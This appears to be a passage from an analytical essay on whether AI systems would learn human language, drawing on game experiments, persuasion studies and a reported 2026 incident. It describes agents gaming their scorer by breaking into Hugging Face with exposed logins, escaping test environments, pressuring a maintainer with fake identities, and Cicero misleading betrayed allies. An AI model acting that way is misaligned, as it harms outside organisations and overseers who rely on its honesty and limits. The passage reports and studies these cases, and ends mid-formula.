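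A conflict between an AI and humanity would differ from chess in ways that make people harder to ignore. AlphaZero was given the exact rules and could play as many practice games as it needed, whereas an AI planning a takeover couldn't keep retrying in the real world until it won. A war could also leave both sides worse off, which can't happen in chess.

### Cooking with people

To measure how much a partner's habits matter, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks can't talk to each other, and they earn 20 points by putting three onions in a pot, waiting for the soup to cook and delivering it in a dish.

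The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to make a program that imitated people, which some of the agents practised with, and the other half to make a second one for testing. Other agents practised only with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents. They did very well with partners of that kind, but with the test program they struggled to match an agent that merely imitated people. The agents that had practised with a human-like partner did much better with the test program.

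Carroll and colleagues then paired agents with 60 people. The agents that had practised with the imitation program beat the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for the human to deliver the soup while the human was filling the bottom one. In another, agents moved as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

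The difference was smaller with real people than with the test program. The researchers guessed that people had worked out what the agents would do and adjusted. If so, the humans were learning the machines' conventions. The researchers also considered whether the main result arose because an erratic partner prepares an agent for more situations, whether or not it resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, since agents that practised with a varied population still did badly with people. But they accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss.

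A later paper, *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), compared ways of choosing the layouts on which an agent trains. The agent worked better with a human-like program in all five test layouts when its training layouts were chosen by the score it earned rather than by how far it fell short of the best possible score.

Some agents have coordinated with people without any human examples. In *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) designed agents to relate the features of an action more easily to the features of their observations. People do this when they have no language in common, for example by holding up three fingers to ask for three apples. The agents arrived at signals that people could interpret. This is an important exception, but it works because three fingers resemble three apples in number. An agent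 would have to learn the word "three" from someone, because the word doesn't resemble the quantity.

### Diplomacy without words

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. An army can support another player's attack, but the two orders have to match exactly, so supporting an attack on Munich doesn't help an ally who attacks Berlin. In the "no-press" version, the players can't talk.

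Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play and first tested it in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. DORA averaged 78% against top human players in 26 games, after a statistical correction for luck. But a program the researchers trained specifically to beat DORA won about 90% of the time. Only perfect play guarantees the result *V*, and a superhuman player can be far from perfect. An AI that had beaten every person it played might still have a weakness that people could exploit if they had enough chances to find it.

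The researchers then trained DORA for the seven-player game and tested agents by placing one among six copies of another. In the scores below, a winner gets the whole point and the survivors of a draw split it, so an agent as good as the others should average 14.3%. SearchBot is an older program that learned from human games. The "human-start" agent also learned from human games, then improved through self-play.

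| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start agent | 2.2% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a separate training run | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did terribly among DORAs, so DORA was not a bad player. The two had probably settled into different equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player can do better by changing only its own. If a player's allies always attack Munich, its best move is to support those attacks. Another group could do equally well by attacking Berlin, and a player that switched groups would fail until it noticed the difference. Thinking harder before switching wouldn't have told it which city to expect. Even two training runs of DORA seem to have arrived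 at different habits.

The human-start agent did so well among SearchBots because self-play had made it stronger and apparently hadn't taken it too far from human habits. But skill could partly make up for unfamiliar habits. DORA scored 22.8%, well above average, when it played among six copies of DipNet, a weaker program that also learned from human games. A machine much more capable than the people around it might also manage without learning their ways.

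SearchBot's 1.1% matters as much for the future of human language as DORA's 11%, because when most players followed machine conventions, the player with human habits needed to learn them. An AI that depended mainly on other AIs might find English no more useful than SearchBot's habits were among DORAs. However, DORA's opponents in the seven-player game were programs trained on human games, not people, and people might have adapted to DORA as the cooks did.

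A later agent, Diplodocus, combined self-play with knowledge of how people play. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, described to Dharna and colleagues a game in which Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which normally means war. It then repeatedly ordered its units to support his, which had no tactical use and looked like an offer of friendship. When he started to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, it immediately launched a crippling attack. This is one player's recollection, and nobody can tell from the moves whether Diplodocus had planned the betrayal from the start. But it illustrates how a machine might win someone's trust without words, provided it has learned how people will interpret its moves.

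### Cicero and the value of talking

In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, an AI system that played the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in English. It scored more than twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Its language model wrote messages to fit the moves Cicero was planning, so Cicero generally told the truth about those moves.

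Cicero was still an unreliable ally. According to Zijlstra, when it planned to betray a player, it generated honest messages about this, but a filter rejected them as bad strategy, so the victim heard nothing. If its plan still involved working with that player afterwards, it often opened the next round with something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". It presumably learned this excuse from human players, who also go quiet. The excuse worked surprisingly well unless Cicero used it repeatedly on the same person.

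Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested whether Cicero's messages helped it win. They ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, with three copies in each game able to send messages and four silent. Depending on the game, the three could send ordinary English, only messages about moves, or random messages taken from old games. The most useful kind of message was worth only 0.2 supply centres more than random ones, compared with 2.8 for playing as France instead of Russia. The true difference between the useful and random messages could easily have been zero.

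These games don't show that talking to people is useless, because copies of the same program share habits and so may have less to discuss than strangers do. The researchers therefore also ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, and a copy won 20 of them.

Before each round of negotiation, the researchers recorded each player's planned moves. They counted persuasion as successful if a player then made a suggested move that was not in the original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, compared with 10.9% for Cicero. The human players also marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other people, although Cicero broke its commitments less often than they did.

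The players knew that at least one opponent was a machine, and they became quite good at identifying it. Their suspicion could explain part of the difference in persuasion. The measurements also have gaps, because the program that identified what each message proposed could miss agreements that formed over a long conversation. Players had only ten minutes to negotiate, which may have favored Cicero because it could write far more messages than they could.

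Cicero seems to have won mainly through strategy. That strategy was partly human, because its developers had trained it on human games. The results therefore suggest that a model of people, combined with good planning, can be more useful than eloquence, but not that Cicero could have done without such a model.

### Language models at the same table

Cicero needed special training to play Diplomacy, but general-purpose language models can now play without it. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each of a range of models play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small language model. Models earned points for surviving longer and holding more centres, plus a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 41.2 points, followed by Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, with 40.6. The lowest score was 29.4.

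Duffy and colleagues noticed that the other players viewed o3 much more favourably than Kimi-K2, even when o3 had a large army. They wondered whether these good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies, so they repeated the games without messages. o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the lack of messages might also have hurt Kimi-K2's play.

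The researchers used another language model to check whether four of the models kept their promises. On average the models broke between 35% and 51% of them. They usually kept promises to stay out of each other's way, but broke most of their promises to support another player or join an attack. Some of the broken promises may have been due to incompetence, because models often issued orders that the rules didn't allow, and the researchers counted a failure to act as a broken promise. In a separate test, one model had to win over six hostile opponents, all played by another small model. Lies and apologies worked better than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness.

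All the players in these experiments were language models, so the results can't show how much talking would help against people. Language models can also play without talking. *DipLLM* (2025) describes one fine-tuned to play Diplomacy without messages. The model averaged a score of 23% in games against several other agents, including a version of Cicero. A player equal to its opponents would have averaged 14.3%.

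How much players gain by talking depends on how they do it. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which language models played Mafia, a game in which the majority must identify a few hidden enemies. In games of 8 to 46 players, the majority did better when everyone spoke at once than when nobody spoke. Making players take turns speaking removed most of this advantage. In games of 70, agents that read eight statements a day did worse than agents that read none.

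### Whether agents invent a human language

In all these games, either the agents couldn't talk or their developers had given them English. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) gave two agents a set of meaningless symbols to communicate with. The answerer could see one of 64 possible objects, which varied in colour, shape and style, with four options for each. The questioner couldn't see the object but had to name two of its properties, such as its colour and shape. Each agent sent one symbol in each of two rounds before the questioner guessed.

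The agents trained on 80% of the objects and learned to name all their properties correctly. The researchers then tested the agents on the rest, which had unfamiliar combinations of familiar properties. If the agents had developed separate words for "red" and "square", they should have been able to describe a red square without having encountered one in training.

When both agents had 64 symbols, they mostly didn't develop such words. Over two rounds, the answerer could give 64 × 64 = 4,096 different replies, far more than it needed to name every object individually. It largely ignored the questions and named the objects instead. For example, symbol 14 followed by symbol 31 meant a filled red triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. The agents had no names for the new objects, and got both properties right only 25.6% of the time.

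The researchers next reduced the vocabulary to 3 symbols for the questioner and 12 for the answerer, one for each property it might need to name. The answerer used pairs of symbols as codes instead of using one symbol per property, and a symbol's meaning depended on the question and the round. It could do this because it still had 12 × 12 = 144 possible replies, while any one question had only 4 × 4 = 16 possible answers. Accuracy on new objects rose only to 38.5%.

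Finally, the researchers gave the answerer just 4 symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Four symbols over two rounds allow 16 replies, and without memory the answerer couldn't make the meaning of its second symbol depend on the first round. The questioner now used one symbol to ask about colour and another to ask about shape, and the answerer's reply to each had a consistent meaning. The two systems got both properties right for 74.4% of the new objects.

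Even this code was not a human language. It had some of the structure of one, but a person would have needed a dictionary to follow it. The agents were tiny and had only 64 objects to talk about. A larger system that had to describe endless new situations might benefit from reusable words even if nobody forced it to use them. But the experiment gives no reason to expect that those words would be English, or that a system with plenty of memory would use a code that people can easily learn.

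### Whether English would survive further training

A language model starts with English, so it doesn't have to invent a language, but it might still stop reasoning in English. Suppose developers reward a model for correct answers to mathematical problems and ignore how it reaches them. Reasoning in English then improves the model's score only if it helps the model reach the correct answer. If an odd mixture of abbreviations and symbols works just as well, the reward doesn't favor English.

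The same could happen between negotiating agents. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2017 system called Deal or No Deal learned to negotiate from human dialogues. If two such agents kept training together and earned points only for the value of their deals, they would need to stay understandable to each other but not to anyone else.

The game experiments give some reason to think human habits can last. Bakhtin and colleagues got their best results with the human-start agent when they kept part of its original knowledge of human play fixed during training and stopped the training early. Developers could similarly keep a model close to human writing while improving its reasoning. AlphaGo Zero is less encouraging, since it discovered the human corner patterns and then replaced some with better ones. Neither program used language, so these are only analogies.

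A model trained partly to talk to customers will have to keep its English for that, but it might use a denser code for its private reasoning. It may, however, reason better in English for some time, since an invented code would have to replace the concepts that human words already express.

### What another language costs

For a system that already knows one human language, learning another can take few resources. Researchers have tested this with Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the test materials as a grammar book, a bilingual word list and 375 sentences with translations. The most useful chapters of the grammar come to about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, which a language model can read in minutes. The model then has to translate between Kalamang and English.

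A model given a grammar book doesn't translate very well, and the grammar explanations may not be the part that helps most. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) compared models given the whole book with models given only its translated example sentences or only its explanations. One test sentence mentioned a hundred coconut leaves. The model given only the examples more or less translated "coconut leaves" but missed the number. The model given only the explanations got the number right but not the leaves, and the model given the whole book did worst. In another sentence, the examples helped the model get the grammar right more than the explanations did.

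These are single sentences, and none of the researchers spoke Kalamang, so they couldn't judge the models' writing in it the same way. But a language model can evidently gain a rough understanding of another language in far less than a week. An AI would need more practice, and probably help from Kalamang speakers, to negotiate a contract in Kalamang.

### What a first language costs

The Kalamang results provide little evidence about a machine that knows no human language, because the grammar and word list explain Kalamang in English. Such a machine would have only untranslated texts. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) addresses translation without matching texts for animal communication, and *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) addresses it for codes that machines have invented.

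A simplified calculation shows why the task might be possible. Suppose a language has 20 words, and the machine knows the 20 meanings but not which meaning belongs to which word. There are 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible dictionaries. A wrong dictionary will turn many sentences into nonsense, such as "the soup ate the fisherman". If each new sentence rules out half of the remaining wrong dictionaries, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 2^*k* of them are left after *k* sentences, and fewer than one is left after 62. With 5,000 words, the machine would need about 54,000 sentences, roughly the number in ten novels.

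The numbers are invented, and they make the task look easier than it would be. Words in different languages don't match one to one, and there could be wrong dictionaries that no number of sentences would rule out. One that swapped "left" and "right" everywhere might never produce nonsense. The machine would also need a cleverer method than trying billions of billions of dictionaries one at a time. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the machine can recognise nonsense, which requires it to know a good deal already about soup, fishermen and what people are likely to say about them.

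A machine that had learned about the world through cameras and robots might have some of this knowledge. It could also watch people talk and connect their words with what was happening, as children do. That would probably take longer than reading a grammar book, and some of it might have to happen at the speed of human conversation. A system that had learned only chess would be much worse off, because it would have to learn about nearly everything else in the world before it could understand sentences about those things.

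Today, a machine could avoid most of the effort of learning a human language by copying a language model or using one as an interpreter, so that effort would matter only if the machine had no access to such models or didn't trust them.

### When a partner can be replaced

In these experiments, agents acquired human habits when their success depended on people or human-like partners, or when their developers had trained them on human examples. Otherwise they seldom did, unless the habit was useful in itself, like a sound chess opening, or was a natural signal, like holding up three fingers to mean three. English is neither, so a system that had never encountered it would have no reason to learn it unless people were involved.

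But the researchers chose the agent's partners. In one of the five kitchens, neither cook could serve a soup without the other, and the agent had no way to replace the human with a copy of itself. It would have scored much better with a copy, because self-play agents did best with their own copies. A powerful AI outside a game might be able to make that replacement. While it still needed human partners, it would do better by learning how they behaved and, where the work required it, how they spoke. If it could replace them with copies of itself, its existing habits would already work.

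## What current AI agents do: persuading people and going around them

Today's leading AI agents can write to people and operate computers, so an agent that needs a file can ask the file's owner for it or try to get it without asking. Recent experiments have measured how well AI systems persuade people when researchers tell them to. Several incidents in 2026 show what agents did when they could choose a method themselves.

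### Persuading people by text

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments totaling nearly 19,000 conversations. It cites a 2023 review which found that earlier AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people. Cicero, also an earlier system, persuaded human Diplomacy players only about half as often as other people did.

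In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved opinions than the control conversations did.

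| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
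| AI systems | Instructions to argue with information | About 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, and the best of them could win £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims but improved by only 1 point, which could have been chance.

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of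 accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

Slowing the AI down changed several things, so the experiment doesn't prove that the number of claims explains the result. But the AI's persuasion looks more like the work of a well-read person who types very fast than like the methods Yudkowsky imagined, which people wouldn't understand even while watching them work.

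In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, talking to a canvasser increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. An AI that needed public support for years would therefore have to keep persuading people, although an effect lasting a few minutes could be enough to get someone to open a door.

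These participants had agreed to a paid conversation with a stranger, and they risked at most a pound. A laboratory worker who gets an email asking her to mix unfamiliar proteins has more to lose, and she can delete it. An AI could email many laboratory workers, though. If 1 in 1,000 agreed to help and another 1 in 1,000 reported the email, 10,000 emails would produce about ten helpers and ten reports. Hackenburg and his co-authors also note that spoken conversations may work differently, and that people may trust an AI less than someone they know.

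The experiments measured how well AIs could persuade people when instructed to. They don't show whether an agent would choose persuasion if it had another way to reach its goal.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without free access to the internet. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later reported that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some found that they could leave messages for one another.

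According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The three investigators, including Cotra, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators stated that, apart from removals they disclosed, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

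The agents were trying to pass their test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, and they could have passed by handing them in. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded from it that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, which OpenAI hadn't set it up to do. They broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked. METR examined 100 of the agents that joined the attack at its busiest time and judged that about 60% were mainly trying to understand the scorer, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' work. OpenAI's account puts more emphasis on the search for solutions.

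The agents worked almost entirely through machines and didn't have to persuade an employee to let them in. They used login details that people had accidentally left exposed on the internet, along with flaws in Hugging Face's software. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one of the company's machines to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. METR found no sign that by July 13, the end of the period it studied, the agents had achieved their goal of finding a general way to fool the scorer.

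RAND's team thought an AI would have to persuade people in order to wipe out humanity. The attack shows that agents can gain control of some important computers without persuading anyone, but killing everyone would require much more than that.

The agents did make a few small attempts to influence people. Some requested access to restricted datasets, and a few got it. One picked a stolen login because the account looked well established, which made approval more likely. Others gave malicious files or code changes innocent-sounding descriptions.

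One agent discovered that it could send email and considered writing politely to the owner of a restricted dataset. It first asked the other agents, and one objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access to something. The first agent dropped the idea, even though these agents were working from a computer that agents had broken into. Perhaps their training had discouraged manipulating people more strongly than misusing computers, but a single exchange can't establish that.

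### How much the agents thought about people

The writer who compared people to the Hawaii chaff flower expected a dangerous AI to do harm without thinking much about people. The agents in the Hugging Face attack partly fit this description. METR found that they often reasoned about how to get past automatic security checks, but rarely and weakly about how to avoid being caught by people. OpenAI also found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. Only three to six of the agents in METR's records considered telling a person what was happening, and none of them did.

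But many of the agents noted that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is closer to Bensinger's machine, which knows what people want and carries on regardless, than to a machine that never works out what they want.

The agents may have been easier to stop because they paid so little attention to people. When Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, one agent seems to have assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. If it had realised that people had noticed the attack, it would have known that waiting wouldn't help.

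METR's findings about what the agents were thinking are uncertain, because the investigators had only a few days to examine more than a thousand very long records. AI agents did much of the reading, and the investigators found that these often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators could have missed a subtle attempt to mislead people.

### Other incidents in 2026

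Other agents also got around restrictions by working through machines. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the AI company Anthropic had described incidents in which agents escaped from their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR had recorded dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Anadolu Agency reported that on July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests.

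The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also supported the persuasion experiments, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In one case, an agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. This doesn't contradict the results of the persuasion experiments, since it was only one attempt, and changing someone's opinion of a policy is different from getting them to act against their own judgement.

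### Why these agents mostly used machines

The choice of test explains much of this pattern. OpenAI had asked its agents to exploit software, so it is unsurprising that they attacked it. They also had no user to talk to while they worked, as one of the few agents that considered reporting the break-in noted. Agents with the same abilities would spend far more time on people if they had to sell insurance.

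Persuasion may also be harder to detect than a break-in. Hugging Face could find traces of the attack on its own computers, and changed some of the stolen login details before OpenAI contacted it. If an agent sends someone a misleading email and gets no reply, there may be nothing to investigate. If the email works, the person may believe they made the decision themselves. The reported incidents could therefore understate how often agents try to influence people.

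All of these agents depended on the people who ran their computers. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and METR couldn't determine why. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all work with the model that had done most of the hacking.

The agents in the attack also had short-term goals. Each had a limited budget for a single task, so it had little reason to make allies who could help it next year. An agent that wanted to keep running for years would have more reason to understand the people who could switch it off, so the attack is poor evidence about how a system with long-term goals would treat people.

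### What language the agents used with each other

The agents wrote very little to people but a great deal to one another. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, including about 63,000 individual messages and about 6,000 files. Most of the files were compressed archives, and many of the others contained program code. So the agents exchanged large amounts of material in machine formats, but they asked questions, shared ideas and assigned work mostly in words.

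The agents' messages used mostly English words. In May, during an earlier training run, an agent left a note that began "Agent seeks", named a missing file and asked anyone who found the file to upload it. By July the messages were harder to read. The first one on the main board ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", which meant roughly that the agent was asking for ideas because no other part of the program used the output of the bug it was supposed to exploit. Other messages also ran abbreviations, task numbers and times together with English words.

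The agents wrote the May note in a file but wrote the July messages as folder names, which probably accounts for much of the odd style. People who dropped words from telegrams could still write ordinary letters, so the odd style doesn't show that the agents were gradually abandoning English.

The agents developed their own conventions within days. They used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a plan. One agent created a mailbox, but no agent ever put a message in it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and others began to use mailboxes and copy the design. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began adding digital signatures to their messages. The agents could explain their conventions in a language they already shared, unlike agents that start without one.

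They also used this language to persuade one another. Some experiments could help the group but were likely to ruin the chances of the agent that ran them, so coordinators looked for volunteers. One agent hesitated because it still had much of its budget left. Others urged it on with "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW", and it agreed, reasoning that it probably had little chance of passing anyway. Another agent tried to delay an experiment it had promised to run. When reminded of the promise, it reasoned that fairness required it to go ahead, though METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment. A few agents offered to trade favours, but most helped without asking for anything in return.

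These exchanges are some of the best evidence so far that machines may keep using human language when no person is involved. But the agents hadn't chosen English from all possible alternatives. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one model and most of the rest on another, and both models had learned English in training. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official messaging tool, and it thinks this training led them to improvise other channels. The attack provides no evidence that a machine without English would learn it to talk to other machines. The agents in Kottur's experiments, which started with meaningless symbols, made up codes.

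Although the messages used English words, the investigators found many of them hard to interpret without a lot of context. Other agents often seemed to understand them immediately, which METR suggested was because the agents ran on the same or similar models and were working on similar tasks. In one message about faking a program's output, an agent asked for a way to "BIND_FORGE", a term the investigators didn't understand. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to work through the rest of the messages.

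## What the argument implies for AI safety

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned English, and investigators could reconstruct much of the attack from what the agents wrote. A machine that had never learned a human language would have left much less to read. It would also have known less about the people it might harm, and nobody could have told it to stop. Whether not knowing human language would make such a machine safer or more dangerous depends on how it could do harm and how people would set its goals.

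### Whether an AI must understand speech to be dangerous

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a man uses the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that makes some futures more likely than others, to get his mother out of a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so he holds up a photo of her, selects her body with a scanner, and sets the device to favour futures in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her into the air. If he had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck.

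The device never receives a sentence, so it can't misunderstand one. A real AI would have to learn something to become powerful, but it might learn chemistry or computer security rather than human language. Not understanding language would still handicap it. It couldn't read its opponents' plans, and like the trading program that didn't foresee the closure of the stock market, it might lose to people who did something it had no way to expect. This suggests that people could sometimes beat such a machine, but doesn't guarantee that they would.

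A low score on a persuasion test is weak reassurance for similar reasons. Suppose an agent trying to get into a laboratory's computers has a 1% chance of persuading an employee to let it in and, independently, a 60% chance of getting in through a software flaw. Its overall chance is 1 − 0.99 × 0.40, or 60.4%. If it had no chance of persuading anyone, its overall chance would still be 60%.

The score would matter much more if the computers had no network connection and only an employee could unlock the room, because every route would then depend on a person. RAND's team thought that wiping out humanity would require persuasion. If they were right, the test is more informative about the risk of extinction than about the risk of stolen login details. Even then, an agent that writes bad emails could get a more eloquent AI to write them.

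A persuasion score may be a poor measure of how capable a system is overall. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the assumption that all intelligent beings can be roughly ranked on a single scale. If AI doesn't fit such a scale, even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that seem obvious, and an excellent result on an IQ test won't show that a system is good at anything else. A poor persuader could therefore be a superb hacker, and the AI systems that outdid champion debaters might be unable to run a chip factory.

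### Fluent language as a warning sign

Jilk argued that an AI could not improve itself out of human control without a faculty for concepts and language, and concluded in 2017 that progress towards such a faculty would be a "harbinger" of superintelligence. People might therefore get some warning. They might also have time to act on it, because an AI whose faculty was still developing probably couldn't stop them from interfering.

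He expected the faculty to develop gradually, though he didn't think this was certain. Even if somebody built it all at once, the system would need time to learn from the world and from people, who could assess it as it learned. The only exception he mentioned was a system that got its concepts from an uploaded human mind, and he thought people would surely see that coming.

In Jilk's view, an AI with the faculty would run out of control only if it also had a drive to improve itself or build successors, and perhaps other abilities, such as handling physical objects. He thought people should not rely on conversation alone to detect the faculty, as in the Turing Test, where a machine tries to pass for a person, because designers can build a machine that passes without the ability the test is supposed to reveal. He proposed also examining the mechanism to see whether words call up the right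 impressions of the world, whether impressions call up the right words, and whether both depend on context. He also proposed testing whether the system could take in human language and then apply it flexibly in actions that affect the physical world.

Language models are now fluent, so either Jilk's warning sign has appeared or fluency isn't what he meant. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. According to an influential account by the philosopher Paul Grice, a guest who says "it's cold in here" means something by it only if she intends her host to recognise the response she wants, such as closing the window. Real communication therefore requires some understanding of other minds, which a speaker can use to cooperate or to deceive.

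Ward found mixed evidence that language models have this understanding. They sometimes did better than people on psychological tests about false beliefs, irony and indirect requests, but their results depended heavily on how researchers worded the questions and how developers had trained the models. Those tests are from 2023 and 2024, and the models have improved since. The agents in the 2026 attack coordinated in words and acted on what they read. This nearly meets Jilk's last test, although they acted on computers rather than physical objects.

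If that is enough, the warning sign has appeared, but it isn't much use any more. Chatbots have been fluent for several years, and none has started the uncontrolled intelligence explosion Jilk described. Because every leading system is fluent, people can't use fluency to tell a dangerous system from a harmless one. If Jilk is right that runaway improvement requires language, its absence would still be reassuring about this one danger. For systems that have language, people would do better to watch for his other conditions, particularly whether a system sets out to build its successor and whether it could stop anyone from interfering.

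### LaCroix's argument that alignment needs language

LaCroix (2022) argued in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that nobody can robustly align an AI's values with people's without linguistic communication. Alignment is robust if it is close enough for what is at stake, so an AI that runs a power grid needs closer alignment than one that recommends films. By LaCroix's account, people and the AI need a system of communication that can combine a limited vocabulary into an unlimited number of new messages, but it doesn't have to be English.

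His argument starts from the principal-agent problem in economics. For example, a car owner (the principal) relies on a mechanic (the agent) who would profit from replacing parts that still work, and she doesn't know which parts need replacing. If she knew everything the mechanic knew and could see everything he did, she could protect herself from his greed by offering a contract that paid only for necessary work.

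Missing information can also cause trouble when both sides want the same thing. If one player picks a number and both get a prize when the other guesses it, the guesser can fail despite the best intentions. LaCroix concluded that the basic problem is missing information and not conflicting values. He completed the argument as follows:

1. Aligning an AI with people is a principal-agent problem in which the agent is a machine.
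2. Solving such a problem requires a way to pass on information, and a more complicated problem requires a more powerful way.
3. Language is uniquely good at passing on complicated information.
4. So sufficiently complicated alignment requires language.

The mechanic example shows a weakness in LaCroix's argument, because the contract works by letting the owner refuse to pay. If the mechanic could take her car and her house whenever he liked, knowing exactly what he was doing wouldn't help her. Similarly, perfect information about the robot's plasma cannon wouldn't help the people guarding the banana. LaCroix acknowledged that his conclusion might depend on an idealised economic model. His conclusion is least convincing for an AI that can eliminate people, because what such an AI does depends on its goals and not on a contract. But he is still right that its makers would have had to convey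 what they wanted while they were building it.

LaCroix also worried about a vicious circle, in which people couldn't align an AI until it had language, but by then it might be too powerful to control. This worry draws on Bostrom's suggestion that a machine with a fully human command of language could also do everything else that human intelligence can, or nearly everything. LaCroix noted that Bostrom might be wrong. Language models support this more hopeful view, since they wrote fluent English years before they could carry out long pieces of work on their own.

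LaCroix rejected that evidence because he didn't think language models had language. He wrote in July 2022, before ChatGPT, that they reproduce the form of language without its meaning, which people then read into it. When someone asked the image generator DALL-E mini for a self-portrait of DALL-E, it produced pictures of white men. The pictures showed only what usually went with the word "self-portrait" in its training data, so they weren't evidence that the program thought it was a white man.

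He was right about the self-portrait, but his own argument needs language only as a way to pass on information. When someone asks an agent in English for last year's invoices and it finds the right ones, the request has passed on the information, whether or not the agent understands it in a deeper sense.

### Whether behaviour alone could teach values

People reveal a lot about what they want without saying anything. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and tries to work out which rewards would explain it, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it is given the rewards and learns how to behave. If this worked well enough, a machine might learn people's values by watching them, without needing language.

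LaCroix objected that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and that the method wrongly assumes people act in the best way for getting what they want. Suppose a machine watches a mother lose at chess to her young daughter every evening. She may be a bad player who wants to win, or a good one who wants to lose. A common model of choice shows why watching more games might not settle this. It makes the probability of choosing action *a* proportional to

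e^(β*R*(*a*)),

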